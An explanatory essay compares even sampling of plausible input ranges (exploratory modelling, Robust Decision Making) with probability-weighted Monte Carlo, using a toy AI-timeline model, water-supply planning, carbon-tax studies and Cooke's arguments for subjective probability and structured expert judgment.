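# Sampling plausible ranges evenly or weighting inputs by probability: two ways to run uncertain models, and their use in AI timelines

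## What the two methods do with the same model

Exploratory modelling and probability-weighted Monte Carlo are two ways of using a computer model when nobody knows the right input values. In both, an analyst runs the model hundreds or thousands of times with different inputs and studies the results together, but the two methods interpret those results differently. An exploratory modeller uses them to survey what would follow from different assumptions, without saying how likely any of it is. A forecaster using probability-weighted Monte Carlo first assigns probabilities to the input values, draws inputs accordingly, and reads the results as a forecast. If 30% of the runs show some outcome, the forecaster gives that outcome a 30% chance. Exploratory work is common in the long-term planning of water systems, where planners increasingly prefer a set of plausible futures to a single prediction,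 as McPhail, Maier and colleagues observe in *Impact of scenario selection on robustness* (2020). Both methods also appear in models of when advanced AI will arrive and how fast it will then improve.

The two methods can use the same code and even the same sample of inputs, so the difference between them is easy to miss. In *Uncertainty, sensitivity and scenario analysis*, Maier, Guillaume and colleagues (2021) describe all such methods as ways of sampling the space of possible model inputs. They write that the mechanics are the same throughout, but that the intent behind the samples and their meaning "can be fundamentally different".

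### Years to a milestone

AI timelines are estimates of when AI will reach some level of ability. Suppose that reaching a certain milestone takes a certain amount of effective compute, which means the computing power that goes into training an AI system, adjusted upward for better algorithms. Let D be the number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of effective compute still needed, and let g be the number of orders of magnitude that developers gain each year. The years left until the milestone are then

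T = D/g.

If the milestone is D orders of magnitude away and progress is g orders of magnitude a year, reaching it takes D/g years. With D = 6 and g = 1.5, that is four years. In this example, D can be anywhere from 2 to 12 and g anywhere from 0.5 to 2. These numbers are illustrative, and the model leaves out nearly everything a serious one would include, such as the possibility that g changes over time.

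A *run* is one execution of the model with one value chosen for every input, such as D = 6 and g = 1.5. The *ensemble* is all the runs made for one study. The *plausible range* of an input extends from the lowest to the highest value the analyst is willing to consider, which for D is 2 to 12. Moallemi, Elsawah and Ryan write in *Towards an Analytical Framework for Experimental Design in Exploratory Modeling* (2018) that analysts usually take these ranges from the literature, experts and physical limits, and that this is one of the most delicate steps in the work. Ranges that are too narrow exclude futures that may happen, and ranges that are too wide produce widely conflicting conclusions.

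The ranges alone show that T lies between 1 and 24 years. The milestone comes soonest with the shortest distance and the fastest pace, 2/2 = 1 year, and latest with the longest distance and the slowest pace, 12/0.5 = 24 years. Two runs are enough because T always rises with D and always falls with g. Bankes (1992), in *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, a note for the research institute RAND, pointed out that in a strongly nonlinear model a smooth change in one input can make the output jump. Testing the extreme values then no longer reveals the range of results, and the analyst has to test values inside the ranges as well.

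Varying one input at a time misses much of the range of T, even in this model. If D stays at its midpoint of 7, varying g gives values of T from 3.5 to 14 years. If g stays at its midpoint of 1.25, varying D gives values from 1.6 to 9.6 years. Neither range reaches the extremes of 1 and 24 years, which require both inputs to change at once. This is the usual reason for varying all inputs together. *Exploratory modeling and analysis tool-based coupling*, a software guide, lists three main ways to do so: plain random draws, Latin hypercubes and Sobol sequences.

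### Where the runs go

Latin hypercubes and Sobol points are *space-filling designs*, which *Latin Hypercubes and Space-filling Designs* (Lin and Tang, 2022) describes as lists of input combinations that fill the region under study as uniformly as possible. To build a Latin hypercube of seven runs, the analyst cuts each input's range into seven equal slices and places the runs so that every slice contains exactly one. Sobol points come from a fixed sequence that stays evenly spread as the analyst adds more points. "Space-filling" has no single strict definition, and designers use several competing measures of evenness. These measures are all based on coverage, meaning how much of the region lies close to some run, and not on how probable the analyst thinks each input combination is.

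Deng, Kang and Lin (2025), in *Design of Experiments for Emulations*, print a seven-run Latin hypercube with coordinates between 0 and 1. Stretching two of its columns to fit the ranges of D and g gives a small ensemble for the timeline model:

| Run | D, orders of magnitude needed | g, orders of magnitude per year | T, years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | 1.33 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 8.6 | 0.59 | 14.7 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 1.46 | 4.1 |
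| 4 | 4.4 | 1.93 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.83 | 3.1 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 1.66 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 10.1 | 1.00 | 10.0 |

Seven runs are too few for real work, and one run per slice does not guarantee good coverage of the combinations. Another pair of columns in the same design has its points roughly along a diagonal, which leaves large areas empty. Designers therefore often add a rule, such as requiring the two closest points to be as far apart as possible.

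The argument for even coverage is that the analyst does not know, before running the model, where its output changes quickly, and a gap between runs could hide such a change. Deng and colleagues make this precise for the common case in which an analyst fits a fast statistical approximation to the finished runs and uses it to estimate the output everywhere else. The approximation's worst error has an upper bound that shrinks as the largest gap shrinks, whether D = 3 is more or less believable than D = 11.

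Forecasters use the same designs. Lin and Tang attribute the popularity of Latin hypercubes largely to how precisely they estimate averages, which is useful to a forecaster who wants expected values. If the output moves in only one direction as each input rises, as T does, an average over a Latin hypercube is at least as precise as an average over the same number of independent random draws. To use a distribution that isn't uniform, the forecaster keeps the design and reads each coordinate as a percentile. Run 1 has a coordinate of 0.555 for g, so g takes the value that the forecaster thinks it has a 55.5% chance of falling below. If the forecaster's distribution is uniform over the plausible range, that value is 55.5% of the way along the range, and the table above stays the same.

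### The share of early runs

*Even sampling* means spreading the runs uniformly over the plausible ranges, with no claim about which values are more likely. The analyst usually varies the inputs independently, so a high D is paired with a low g as often as with a high one. Moallemi and colleagues describe using independent uniform distributions between lower and upper bounds as a common approach.

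How many runs of the timeline model then reach the milestone within five years? Fix g for a moment. A run is early when D/g is at most 5, which is to say when D is at most 5g. The range of D starts at 2 and is 10 wide, so the early share of the runs at that value of g is

(5g − 2)/10.

At the slowest pace, g = 0.5, the share is 5%. At g = 1 it is 30%, and at g = 2 it is 80%. Averaging over all values of g gives the share for the whole ensemble, and since the formula is a straight line in g, its average over an even spread equals its value at the midpoint, g = 1.25:

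(5 × 1.25 − 2)/10 = 0.425.

So 42.5% of the runs reach the milestone in five years or less. (The little ensemble of seven has three such runs, or 43%, which is partly luck.)

Whether a spread is even depends on the units. D counts factors of ten, so an even spread over D is a *log-uniform distribution* over the amount of compute rather than an even one. It gives equal probability to equal ratios, so the range from 1 to 10 gets as much as the range from 10 to 100.

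### Two readings of one ensemble

In RAND's *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993), Bankes defines *exploratory modelling* as using computational experiments to help reason about systems with significant uncertainty, and distinguishes it from using models to predict. An analyst runs a model many times to learn what follows from different assumptions. Bankes treats each run as an experiment on the model itself, which supplies a step in an argument of the form "if we assume X, then Y follows". In *Managing deep uncertainty*, Kwakkel calls a run a "what-if" experiment and adds that an analyst seldom learns much from a single run, so the analyst studies the whole set of runs together.

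An exploratory reader of the timeline ensemble therefore reports which combinations of inputs give an early date. The milestone arrives within five years when D is at most five times g. No pace in the plausible range is fast enough if more than 10 orders of magnitude are missing, and every pace is fast enough if fewer than 2.5 are missing. Between those values the answer depends on g, so somebody who cares about the five-year mark has reason to learn more about both inputs. These results do not depend on how densely the runs fill any part of the region. Doubling the number of runs with fast growth would push the early share above 42.5% but would not move the dividing line D = 5g.

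*Probability-weighted Monte Carlo* means drawing inputs at random from distributions that express belief, so that the share of runs with an outcome estimates its probability. A forecaster can use the same ensemble to say that an early milestone is 42.5% likely, but only if the uniform distributions match what the forecaster believes. That condition is demanding because the forecaster must think D is as likely to fall between 2 and 3 as between 6 and 7 or between 11 and 12, must give no chance to a D of 13, and must believe that learning the true g would not change the probabilities for D. If the analyst chose the uniform distributions to avoid gaps, 42.5% describes the design of the study and is not an estimate of the chance of an early milestone.

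Maier and colleagues illustrate the choice with a reservoir. A manager who can put a probability distribution on rainfall should propagate it through the model to find the probability that the water will rise too high. If the question is about climate change and the model starts at the river's inflow, everything upstream of the inflow has to enter as scenarios. They caution that such a set of scenarios does not measure the uncertainty of the output, because nobody can assume that it captures the future fully.

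Analysts who decline to assign probabilities usually do so because of *deep uncertainty*, in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities of its inputs. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* also includes disagreement about how to value the outcomes. It is debatable how often deep uncertainty occurs. A reader who replied to Kwakkel's essay thought it unusual to be able to list scenarios but have no basis for judging which are more likely. Kwakkel answered that many problems mix deeply uncertain factors with others that ordinary risk analysis can handle, and that disagreement over the probability of a scenario is typical in decisions such as large infrastructure projects. In the timeline model, two experts might agree on g from recent data but disagree completely about D.

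### Where the schools part

Exploratory modellers often call their analyses *scenario-neutral*, meaning that the conclusions are not supposed to depend on how likely the scenarios are. The dividing line D = 5g fits that description. Many studies also compute a *robustness score*, which measures how well a strategy does across an ensemble, often as the fraction of runs in which it meets a target. Suppose a government programme needs five years to prepare for the milestone. The milestone takes longer than that in 57.5% of runs, so the programme's robustness score is 57.5%. The score changes whenever the density of the runs changes, just as the forecaster's probability does. The two schools disagree on three questions.

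Even sampling may not be neutral. Reed (2020), in *Exploring How Our Models and Modelling Shape Scenario Discovery*, explains that analysts in this tradition treat futures as equally likely at first and judge their relevance later, but holds that no way of exploring is strictly neutral. Somebody has to choose the ranges, the units and whether to treat the inputs as independent, and those choices may amount to weights that nobody has defended.

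Another question is whether a fraction of runs can be interpreted as anything other than a probability. The programme succeeds in 57.5% of runs, and a forecaster who assigned uniform probabilities across the input ranges would also give it a 57.5% chance of success. An exploratory modeller who ranks strategies by these fractions needs to explain what they mean if they are not probabilities.

If the same strategy comes out ahead under every reasonable way of placing or weighting the runs, the choice between them matters little in practice. There is some evidence that the choice does matter. A study of water users in the Colorado River basin, *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?*, compared four ways of choosing the scenarios and found that the users' robustness rankings differed between them.

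## The case for sampling ranges without likelihoods

Exploratory modellers leave out likelihoods because they think that nobody has probabilities worth using for some problems, and that people can often decide well without them. Bankes reached this position through military simulation. Computer models had succeeded with nuclear explosions and digital wind tunnels, where engineers could check predictions against experiments. Combat modellers had no such check, since nobody can run experiments on a third world war. Bankes argued that when nobody can show that a model is correct, analysts can't safely draw a conclusion from it without examining the alternatives. The exploratory modelling that Bankes set out for RAND in 1993 therefore has the analyst look for conclusions that hold across all plausible models.

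In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) applied this idea to policies whose effects last for decades. Over such periods a new technology or a political revolution could outweigh everything an analyst had thought to include, and "there is simply no way of knowing the likelihood of the key events". They proposed that decision makers ask which strategy performs reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of plausible futures, instead of which is best given a forecast. RAND researchers built a procedure called *Robust Decision Making* (RDM) around this question.

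### How Robust Decision Making works

RDM starts from a decision that somebody has to make. The analysts and decision makers first list the uncertainties outside the decision makers' control, the levers the decision makers can pull, the relationships that connect levers and uncertainties to results (usually a simulation model), and the measures they will use to judge those results.

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a wholesale water supplier in Southern California, used this approach. The agency's 2005 long-range plan called for raising its use of groundwater by 75% and of recycled water by 600%, but did not consider climate change. The uncertainties included the future climate, the price of imported water and the agency's ability to meet its recycling goal. The agency's options included recycling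 more water, storing water in wet years and helping customers use less. It judged the plan by its cost, including the cost of any shortages, and counted it as failing if it cost at least 20% more than the best estimate.

The analysts then ran the model on 200 combinations of inputs, and the plan failed in about 120 of them. Next they looked for what the failures had in common, a step RDM analysts call *scenario discovery*. It uses statistical algorithms to search the runs for a short description of the inputs that make the plan fail. Three of the six uncertain inputs mattered. The plan became too expensive if precipitation fell by 10% or more, the share of it reaching the aquifers fell by 3% or more, and climate change hit imports harder than expected. If even one of these did not happen, the plan should do reasonably well.

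Knowing how a plan fails helps people improve it. The analysts tested a version that began with the same actions but had the agency compare supply with demand every five years and take corrective steps if the gap passed a set threshold. It failed in about 30 cases. Adding more recycling and storage early on reduced that number to 25, and the agency chose this option. Analysts can repeat this process many times, using a computer to search for futures in which each new strategy fails, until the decision makers settle on a strategy.

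### Carbon taxes and technology subsidies

In an early use of RDM, Robalino and Lempert (2000) asked in *Carrots and sticks for new technology* whether governments that tax carbon emissions should also subsidise low-emission technologies, a question that divides people politically. Their model simulated energy producers choosing among high-, medium- and low-emission technologies. The producers know little about a new technology until they have tried it or heard from others who have, and its costs may fall as more of them adopt it. A good technology can therefore fail to spread because each producer is waiting for others to adopt it first, and a subsidy might prompt some to start.

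Robalino and Lempert compared a tax, a subsidy, both together and no action. The tax and subsidy changed in response to events. For example, the tax fell back to its starting level in a recession, and the subsidy ended once the technology had either reached a target market share or failed to catch on in the time allowed.

The model had 30 uncertain inputs, with plausible ranges from economic research. One was the elasticity of economic growth with respect to energy costs, which measures how strongly growth responds when energy prices rise. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) gives its range as 0 to 0.1. Robalino and Lempert also required each combination of inputs to reproduce the previous fifty years of economic growth and of market shares for energy technologies. Too many combinations passed this test to run them all. A genetic algorithm, which searches by repeatedly altering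 and recombining its best candidates, picked out 1,611 that were as different from one another as possible. Although all 1,611 fitted the past, the emissions they produced in the model for the middle of the 21st century differed by up to a factor of ten. The historical record would therefore have been little help in assigning them probabilities.

The study scored each strategy by its *regret*, meaning how far it falls short of the best strategy in the same future:

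regret of a strategy = result of the best strategy in that future − result of this strategy in that future.

The result here was the present value of world economic output. If the best strategy in some future yields output worth 100 and the tax alone yields 97, the tax has a regret of 3. Even in a future where every strategy yields little, the best one has a regret of zero.

The tax alone and the combination of tax and subsidy consistently beat the other two strategies. To choose between them, Robalino and Lempert picked the five inputs most closely tied to emissions and held the rest at their averages. Four concerned obstacles to adoption, such as producers' aversion to risk and how quickly they learn from one another. The fifth was the damage from climate change. The tax alone did best when the obstacles and the damage were small, and the combination did best otherwise. Adding the subsidy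 where the tax alone was better did little harm, but leaving it out where the combination was better did a lot.

Robalino and Lempert plotted the probability of serious obstacles against the probability of high climate damage and marked where the preferred strategy changes. They did not say which of these situations the world is in, but readers can apply their own probabilities. Someone who considers both serious obstacles and high damage at least moderately likely should favour the combination.

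Finally, Robalino and Lempert searched the inputs they had set aside, looking for a future that would overturn this conclusion. The search ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found none. This supports the conclusion, although a search through so many combinations can miss such a future.

### Coverage

A forecaster who draws inputs from a peaked distribution gets most runs near the peak. In the timeline model, if D is below 2.5, the milestone arrives within five years at every plausible pace. Spreading 1,000 runs evenly over the range from 2 to 12 puts 50 of them below 2.5. If the forecaster instead draws D from a bell curve centred on 7 with a standard deviation of 1.5, cut off at the ends of the range, only about one run in 1,000 falls there. One run is too few to show where the failing region ends or which strategy copes best inside it.

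Lempert and colleagues add that it is safer to include too many futures than too few. Analysts can later examine an implausible future, if it turns out to matter, and discard it, but they can't examine an important future they left out. Lempert and colleagues reason that a diverse enough ensemble probably contains something close to the future that will actually happen, so a claim that is true of every run will be true of that future as well.

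*Exploratory Modeling for Understanding Water Scarcity in Coupled Human-Natural Systems* (Hadjimichael, 2026) illustrates what a handful of scenarios can miss. It reports on hundreds of thousands of plausible scenarios for the Upper Colorado River Basin. The main cause of shortages differed between water users, and for a single user it could differ between mild and severe shortages, so a planner who studied only typical years could prepare for the wrong cause.

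Sampling ranges evenly also leaves gaps, however, and they grow quickly with the number of inputs. Elder, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues (2026) favour exploration, but in *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* they consider it impossible to explore an energy systems model completely. If each of N inputs can be low, central or high, there are 3^N combinations. For 30 inputs that is about 206 trillion, far more than 1,611 runs could cover. At a million runs a second, a computer would need more than six years to run every combination.

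An even spread of inputs also doesn't produce an even spread of results. Suppose an outcome depends on the average of 30 independent inputs, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. High values of some inputs usually cancel low values of others, so fewer than one run in 10,000 has an average below 0.3. An analyst could cover each input's whole range and still see almost no extreme outcomes.

This problem is more serious when a failure requires more inputs to go wrong together. The water plan failed in more than half of its 200 runs, and the failures depended on three inputs, so almost any spread of runs would have found them. A failure that happens only when five inputs are each in the worst tenth of their range takes up one part in 100,000 of the input space, and 1,611 evenly spread runs would probably miss it. Sampling from a distribution that peaks in the middle would be even less likely to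 find it. Elder and colleagues point out that the problem is often smaller in practice than the number of combinations suggests, because many inputs move together or hardly affect the result.

The coverage argument holds when even sampling is compared with sampling from peaked distributions, but it does not show that even sampling is the best way to find failures. In 1992, Bankes accepted that nobody can search all plausible models and recommended using human judgement to guide a search for critical cases. Robalino and Lempert similarly used one algorithm to find futures that differed as much as possible and another to look for counterexamples. For models with many inputs, the argument supports deliberately searching for failures more strongly than it supports sampling evenly.

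### Agreement

Lempert and colleagues expected the parties to a long-term policy debate to choose whatever subjective probabilities best supported positions they already held for financial, ideological or other reasons. If an analysis cannot start until everyone accepts the same probabilities, the parties have good reason to fight over them and may never discuss the strategies.

RDM requires people to agree only on the strategy, and they can do so for different reasons. One person may put the chance of high climate damage at 40% and another at 90%. Both can support a carbon tax with a subsidy, as long as neither thinks serious obstacles to adoption are unlikely. Lempert and colleagues report that the water agency built a consensus for its new plan that included ratepayers who were doubtful about climate change. This is RAND's account of its own project, and it does not show that a probabilistic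 analysis would have failed to persuade the same people.

People can agree in this way only if some strategy does well by everyone's standards. Someone who thinks high damage and serious obstacles are both improbable will still want the tax alone. In their 2003 book, Lempert and colleagues concede that analysts rarely find a strategy that performs well in every plausible future and by every party's values. Somebody usually has to judge which futures should count for more. By then the parties at least know which of their disagreements affect the choice. The ratepayers and the agency, for instance, could leave most of their differences about the climate unresolved.

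### False precision

A probability that an expert supplied reluctantly looks the same in a computer as one based on thousands of measurements. Bankes warned that models can create an "illusion of analytic certainty" about poorly understood problems. Lempert and colleagues thought that interviewing experts carefully would not fix this for the distant future, because experts consistently underestimate how likely they are to be surprised. A strategy that is optimal under mistaken probabilities may then do badly in the actual future.

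Elder and colleagues raise this worry in the energy paper from April 2026. They argue that people have often given projections from the large models governments use to plan energy systems "more authority than their evidence can bear". The errors have gone both ways. Biofuels, hydrogen and carbon capture featured prominently in modelled plans, although their use depends on factors such as land and public acceptance that the models only partly represent. Solar panels and batteries repeatedly improved faster than expected. Elder and colleagues object to relying on the projections to predict such developments, but they do not fault the modellers for failing to foresee them.

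Elder and colleagues would prefer modellers to report explanations rather than numerical projections. For example, a modeller might project that a policy which shields investors from risk will increase onshore wind capacity by 20–50%. Elder and colleagues would rather the modeller report that the policy lowers interest rates and so makes wind farms cheaper to finance. Economists and investors can check that explanation without trusting the model, and it may still hold if the projected percentages turn out wrong.

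A convenient assumption can reverse the conclusion of a policy analysis, as it did in a dispute over terrorism insurance. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for insurers against very large attacks. Lempert and colleagues recount that the Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury both estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. Both had assumed that without it a future Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after an attack. RAND varied 17 inputs, including this compensation, which ranged from 0 to 100% of uninsured losses, and found that the guarantee saved taxpayers money over a very wide range of assumptions. If the two bodies had assumed almost any level of compensation above zero, they would have reached the opposite conclusion. The example is strong evidence against filling a gap with a single number, but weaker evidence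 against using probabilities, since a forecaster could have put a wide distribution on what Congress would pay.

Some writers on scenarios would judge futures by whether they are plausible, regardless of how probable they are. Derbyshire (2022), in *Increasing preparedness for extreme events using plausibility-based scenario planning*, uses COVID-19 to argue for this approach. Many countries were badly prepared even though pandemics were a known threat and inevitable in the long run. Nobody could say when the next would come or what it would be like. A government that plans only a few years ahead can easily neglect an event that is unlikely in any one year, whereas a plausible pandemic scenario raises the question of how to respond. But Derbyshire also blames short planning horizons and policymakers' limited attention, which would remain problems under either method. A probabilistic analysis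 that gave full weight to the losses from a pandemic could also justify preparing for one.

In *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, Derbyshire found a theoretical basis for plausibility in the work of the economist G. L. S. Shackle. Derbyshire (2025) is more doubtful in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, because people judge plausibility, like probability, from past outcomes and known possibilities. Replacing a distribution with a range avoids inventing a likelihood for each value, but it does not help with a future that nobody has thought of. Elder and colleagues add that several hundred scenarios can give a false impression that a study has explored all the uncertainty.

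### Existence

A single run can refute a claim that something cannot happen. Suppose someone claims that the milestone in the timeline model must be more than five years away if progress stays below one order of magnitude a year. In the fifth run of the small ensemble, progress is 0.83 orders of magnitude a year and the milestone arrives in 3.1 years, because D is only 2.5. The claim is therefore false within the plausible ranges, however few runs resemble this one. Bankes wrote of the "existence proof provided by a single plausible model", which can disprove a mistaken common-sense belief.

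The run disproves the claim about the real milestone only if the run is plausible, meaning that D could really be 2.5 and that dividing D by g is a fair way to describe progress. Bankes held that an analyst must use evidence from outside the model to show that a run is relevant. Elder and colleagues give modellers checks for surprising results: whether a bug caused them, whether other reasonable data or another reasonable way of representing the system would remove them, and whether another explanation fits as well. A run that passes these checks shows that a failure is possible, but one run cannot establish how much anyone should spend to prevent it.

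### Conclusions that do and do not need weights

Some conclusions in these studies, like the dividing line in the timeline model, do not depend on how the analyst spread the runs across the input ranges. Another such conclusion is that the water plan becomes too expensive when three conditions hold together. If one strategy beats another in every plausible future, it is the better choice whatever probabilities are assigned to those futures. Robalino and Lempert's map also requires no prior view about which future is likely, because it shows how probable high damage and serious obstacles would have to be for the subsidy to be worthwhile.

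Counts of failures depend on where in the ranges the runs fall, as the 42.5% share of early runs did. The fall from 120 failures to about 30 is an improvement under any weighting if the adaptive plan fails only where the original plan also failed. If it also fails in some new cases, its advantage depends on how likely those cases are, and we can't tell from the two totals whether it is better.

Weights can also enter in the middle of a study. Robalino and Lempert chose their five inputs by how strongly each correlated with emissions across the runs, and those correlations depend on how the runs are spread over the input ranges. Scenario discovery's statistical descriptions usually miss a few failing runs and include a few successful ones, so their exact boundaries can also shift with the sample. Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether robustness as a standard of choice relies on a hidden uniform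 probability. That objection affects the counts of runs far more than the claim that a plan can fail.

### When the defenders of RDM use probabilities

These writers would all keep probabilistic analysis for some problems. Lempert and colleagues write that formal decision analysis is the only logically consistent basis for a decision when its assumptions hold. They consider it rigorous to put probabilities on an ensemble if the probabilities come from measured frequencies, as they often do in engineering. They also see a use for distributions late in a study, once the analyst has reduced the important uncertainties to a few, to find how different the probabilities would have to be to change the conclusion.

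A 2006 paper by Lempert and others, which Mogensen and Thorstad quote, recommends Bayesian decision analysis when risks are well defined. This method finds the optimal strategy by weighting each outcome by its probability. The paper favors robustness only when uncertainties are deep. The 2013 brief also accepts that predicting first and acting on the prediction works well when the predictions are accurate and uncontroversial.

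The condition can hold for one input of a model and fail for another. Lempert and colleagues thought scientists might agree on a probability distribution for climate sensitivity (how much the planet warms for a given rise in greenhouse gases) that would convince any reasonable party. They saw no prospect of such agreement on how likely new technology is to make cutting emissions much cheaper. A model of climate policy needs both inputs, so an analyst who follows their advice could put a distribution on the first and only a range on the second.

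## The case for putting probabilities on the inputs

Roger Cooke's reasoning implies that the analyst in that climate example should also put a distribution on the cost of new technology. Cooke is a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology and at Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington. In *Deep and shallow uncertainty in messaging climate change*, Cooke (2014) discusses a definition of deep uncertainty as uncertainty that is hard to quantify because it has many scientific and social causes. He writes that such uncertainty is "standard fare" for professional uncertainty analysts, and he thinks the term has become an "apology for not quantifying uncertainties".

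### What Knight meant

Writers who hold that some uncertainties have no probabilities often cite the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risk from uncertainty in a 1921 book. *The Risky Language of Climate Uncertainty* compares Knight's risk to picking a card from a deck, where anyone can work out the chance of a spade. On the usual reading, uncertainty covers cases where nobody can work out such a chance, including climate change.

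Cooke objects that these writers overlook Knight's next chapter, in which Knight allowed the terms "'objective' and 'subjective' probability to designate the risk and uncertainty respectively". Knight had no way to measure subjective probability, because Frank Ramsey did not work out the first method until 1926. But Knight suggested judging a businessman's estimates by his decisions in many other kinds of situations, which is close to how analysts score experts today.

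Cooke's reading weakens the appeal to Knight, but RAND's definition of deep uncertainty does not depend on Knight. The probabilist still has to show that people have usable probabilities for deeply uncertain questions.

### From bets to a probability

Ramsey's idea was to infer people's beliefs from the bets they prefer. Cooke presents a later version, which Leonard Savage published in 1954. Suppose a person who prefers $10,000 to $100 is offered two bets on the football World Cup. One pays $10,000 if France wins and $100 otherwise. The other pays $10,000 if the United States wins and $100 otherwise. If the person prefers the bet on France, then by Savage's definition they consider a French win more probable than an American one. This ranks the two outcomes but doesn't yet give either a numerical probability.

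A person can estimate their probability for an event by comparing it with a set of events they consider equally probable. For example, the event might be that D, the distance to the milestone in the timeline model, is below 5, and the comparison might be a raffle with 100 tickets that the person thinks are equally likely to win. The person chooses between receiving a prize if D is below 5 and receiving the same prize if one of ten chosen tickets wins. If they prefer the bet on D, the number of chosen tickets rises to twenty, then thirty, and so on. Someone who prefers the bet on D to 30 tickets, but prefers 31 tickets to the bet on D, has a probability between 30% and 31%. A raffle with more tickets gives a more precise estimate.

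This produces one consistent set of probabilities only if the person's preferences obey certain rules:

- The person can rank any two bets.
- The ranking is transitive, so someone who ranks France above the United States and the United States above Belgium also ranks France above Belgium.
- The size of the prize makes no difference to the ranking.
- Adding the same outcome to both bets makes no difference either. Someone who prefers France to the United States must prefer "France or Belgium" to "the United States or Belgium", because if Belgium wins, both bets pay the same.

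Many people break the last rule when they know the odds of one bet but not of the other. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. People tend to prefer a bet on red to a bet on black. They also tend to prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", although the only change is that yellow now wins in both bets. No probability for black fits both choices, because the first implies that it is below one third and the second that it is above one third.

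Cooke compares the rules to those of logic, which prescribe how people should reason even if they don't reason that way. He cites a 1968 study by McCrimmon in which business executives willingly corrected their violations once they knew of them. A defender of deep uncertainty can reply that it is reasonable to be wary of unknown odds. Someone who is wary in this way has no single probability for black, so the derivation does not apply to them. Some theorists would use imprecise probabilities here, meaning a set of distributions instead of one, but Cooke doubts that this helps. The derivation is unlikely to persuade anyone who rejects its rules, but it does show that a person who accepts them already has probabilities, even for events that have never happened.

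It also changes the meaning of the complaint that nobody knows the distribution. On this view a probability is a person's degree of belief, so there is no hidden fact to be ignorant of. But the person still needs to know what the bet is about. Cooke calls uncertainty from undefined terms *shallow*, and quotes an adage: "If you don't know what it means, you can't be uncertain about it." So nobody can bet on D until somebody specifies what would count as reaching the milestone.

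### The limits of personal probability

A person can obey all of Savage's rules and still be badly wrong, because the rules ensure only that their judgments agree with the axioms of probability, not with the facts. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) calls agreement with the axioms *coherence* and agreement with the facts *correspondence*.

The first limit of the theory that Cooke lists is that its probabilities are personal. Two experts can both be coherent and still disagree completely about D. If their beliefs meet certain mathematical conditions, they will converge as they observe the same events, but when the event in question is decades away, they may have little to observe in the meantime. Lempert and colleagues doubted that the parties to a long-term policy dispute would ever share a distribution, and Savage's theorem does not imply that they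 will. The theory also offers no other way to reach a consensus.

Bets also fail to measure beliefs about things the bettor controls. Cooke gives the example of whether he will clean his cellar next week. He would rather bet on a coin landing heads if the prize were $10, but he would bet on cleaning the cellar if the prize were $1 million, and would presumably then clean it. He concludes that analysts should not put probability distributions on choices they control. RDM also keeps decision makers' choices separate from the uncertainties.

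### Chains of reasoning

In 2010 the US National Research Council based its main conclusion about climate change on six statements, including that the Earth is warming and that human activities explain most of the recent warming. The council had either high confidence in each statement, which it defined as at least an 80% chance of being correct, or very high confidence, which it defined as at least 90%. Cooke asks how confident anyone should be that all six are true.

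If each statement has exactly an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all six are true can be anything from 0 to 80%. It is 80% if the statements are always all true or all false together, and about 26% if they are independent (six 0.8s multiplied together). It can be zero because six 20% chances of error add up to more than 100%, so at least one statement could be false in every possible case. Cooke gives a smaller example with a random whole number from 1 to 10. There is an 80% chance that it is below 9 and an 80% chance that it is above 2, but only a 60% chance that both hold.

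The climate statements overlap a good deal, since humans cannot have caused most of the warming unless there has been some warming. Their joint probability is therefore probably towards the upper end, but readers have to work that out. To calculate the joint probability, they would need the probability of each statement given the others.

Ranges have a similar problem. Cooke quotes a warning from a 1983 US Nuclear Regulatory Commission guide that carrying simple ranges through an analysis generally leads to "an unrealistic range of results". In the timeline model, the ranges allow anything from 1 to 24 years, but if D and g have independent uniform distributions, 90% of the probability lies between 1.8 and 14.6 years.

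The difference grows as the chain gets longer. Suppose a project has ten stages, each lasting between one and three years. The ranges put the total between 10 and 30 years. If the lengths are independent and uniformly distributed, there is a 90% chance that the total is between 17 and 23 years. But if a shortage of engineers slows every stage equally, so that all ten take the same time, the total is spread evenly between 10 and 30 years and the 90% interval widens to 11–29. A forecaster who wrongly assumes independence will therefore be far too confident. Cooke puts the modelling of dependence between many inputs at the top of his list of research needs.

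### Choosing between costly options

People choosing between expensive options act on some view of the odds, whether or not they state it. If a sea wall costs $10 million and would prevent $100 million of flood damage, it pays for itself on average when the chance of the flood is above 10%. A council that wants to minimise expected costs and rejects the wall is acting as if the chance were lower.

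Cooke describes twelve experts who estimated in 2012 how much Greenland's ice sheet would add to sea level by 2100. At one extreme, an expert was 95% sure it would add less than 15 cm, while at the other, an expert saw a 5% chance that it would add more than 120 cm. These beliefs call for different coastal defences, and a planner who is told only that both are plausible still has to choose which defences to build.

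RDM can postpone this judgement, but a government that uses Robalino and Lempert's map to decide on a technology subsidy still has to judge which part of the map matches the real world. It may not need a precise distribution to do so. The council with the sea wall, for example, only needs to know whether the chance of a flood is above or below 10%. Decision makers therefore need some view of the odds, but not necessarily a full distribution for each of 30 inputs.

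### Structured expert judgment

When experts disagree as much as they did about Greenland, an analyst could get almost any result by choosing whom to believe. *Structured expert judgment* combines experts' judgments using rules fixed in advance. Cooke published the best-known version, the Classical Model, in 1991. The experts accept the method before they see the result, and they don't have to adopt the result as their own belief.

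Each expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile for every unknown quantity. The expert is 90% sure that the true value lies between the outer two numbers. The experts also answer *calibration questions*, which ask about quantities from their own field whose true values the analyst knows or will soon learn. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) reports that panels have on average 11 experts and 14 calibration questions.

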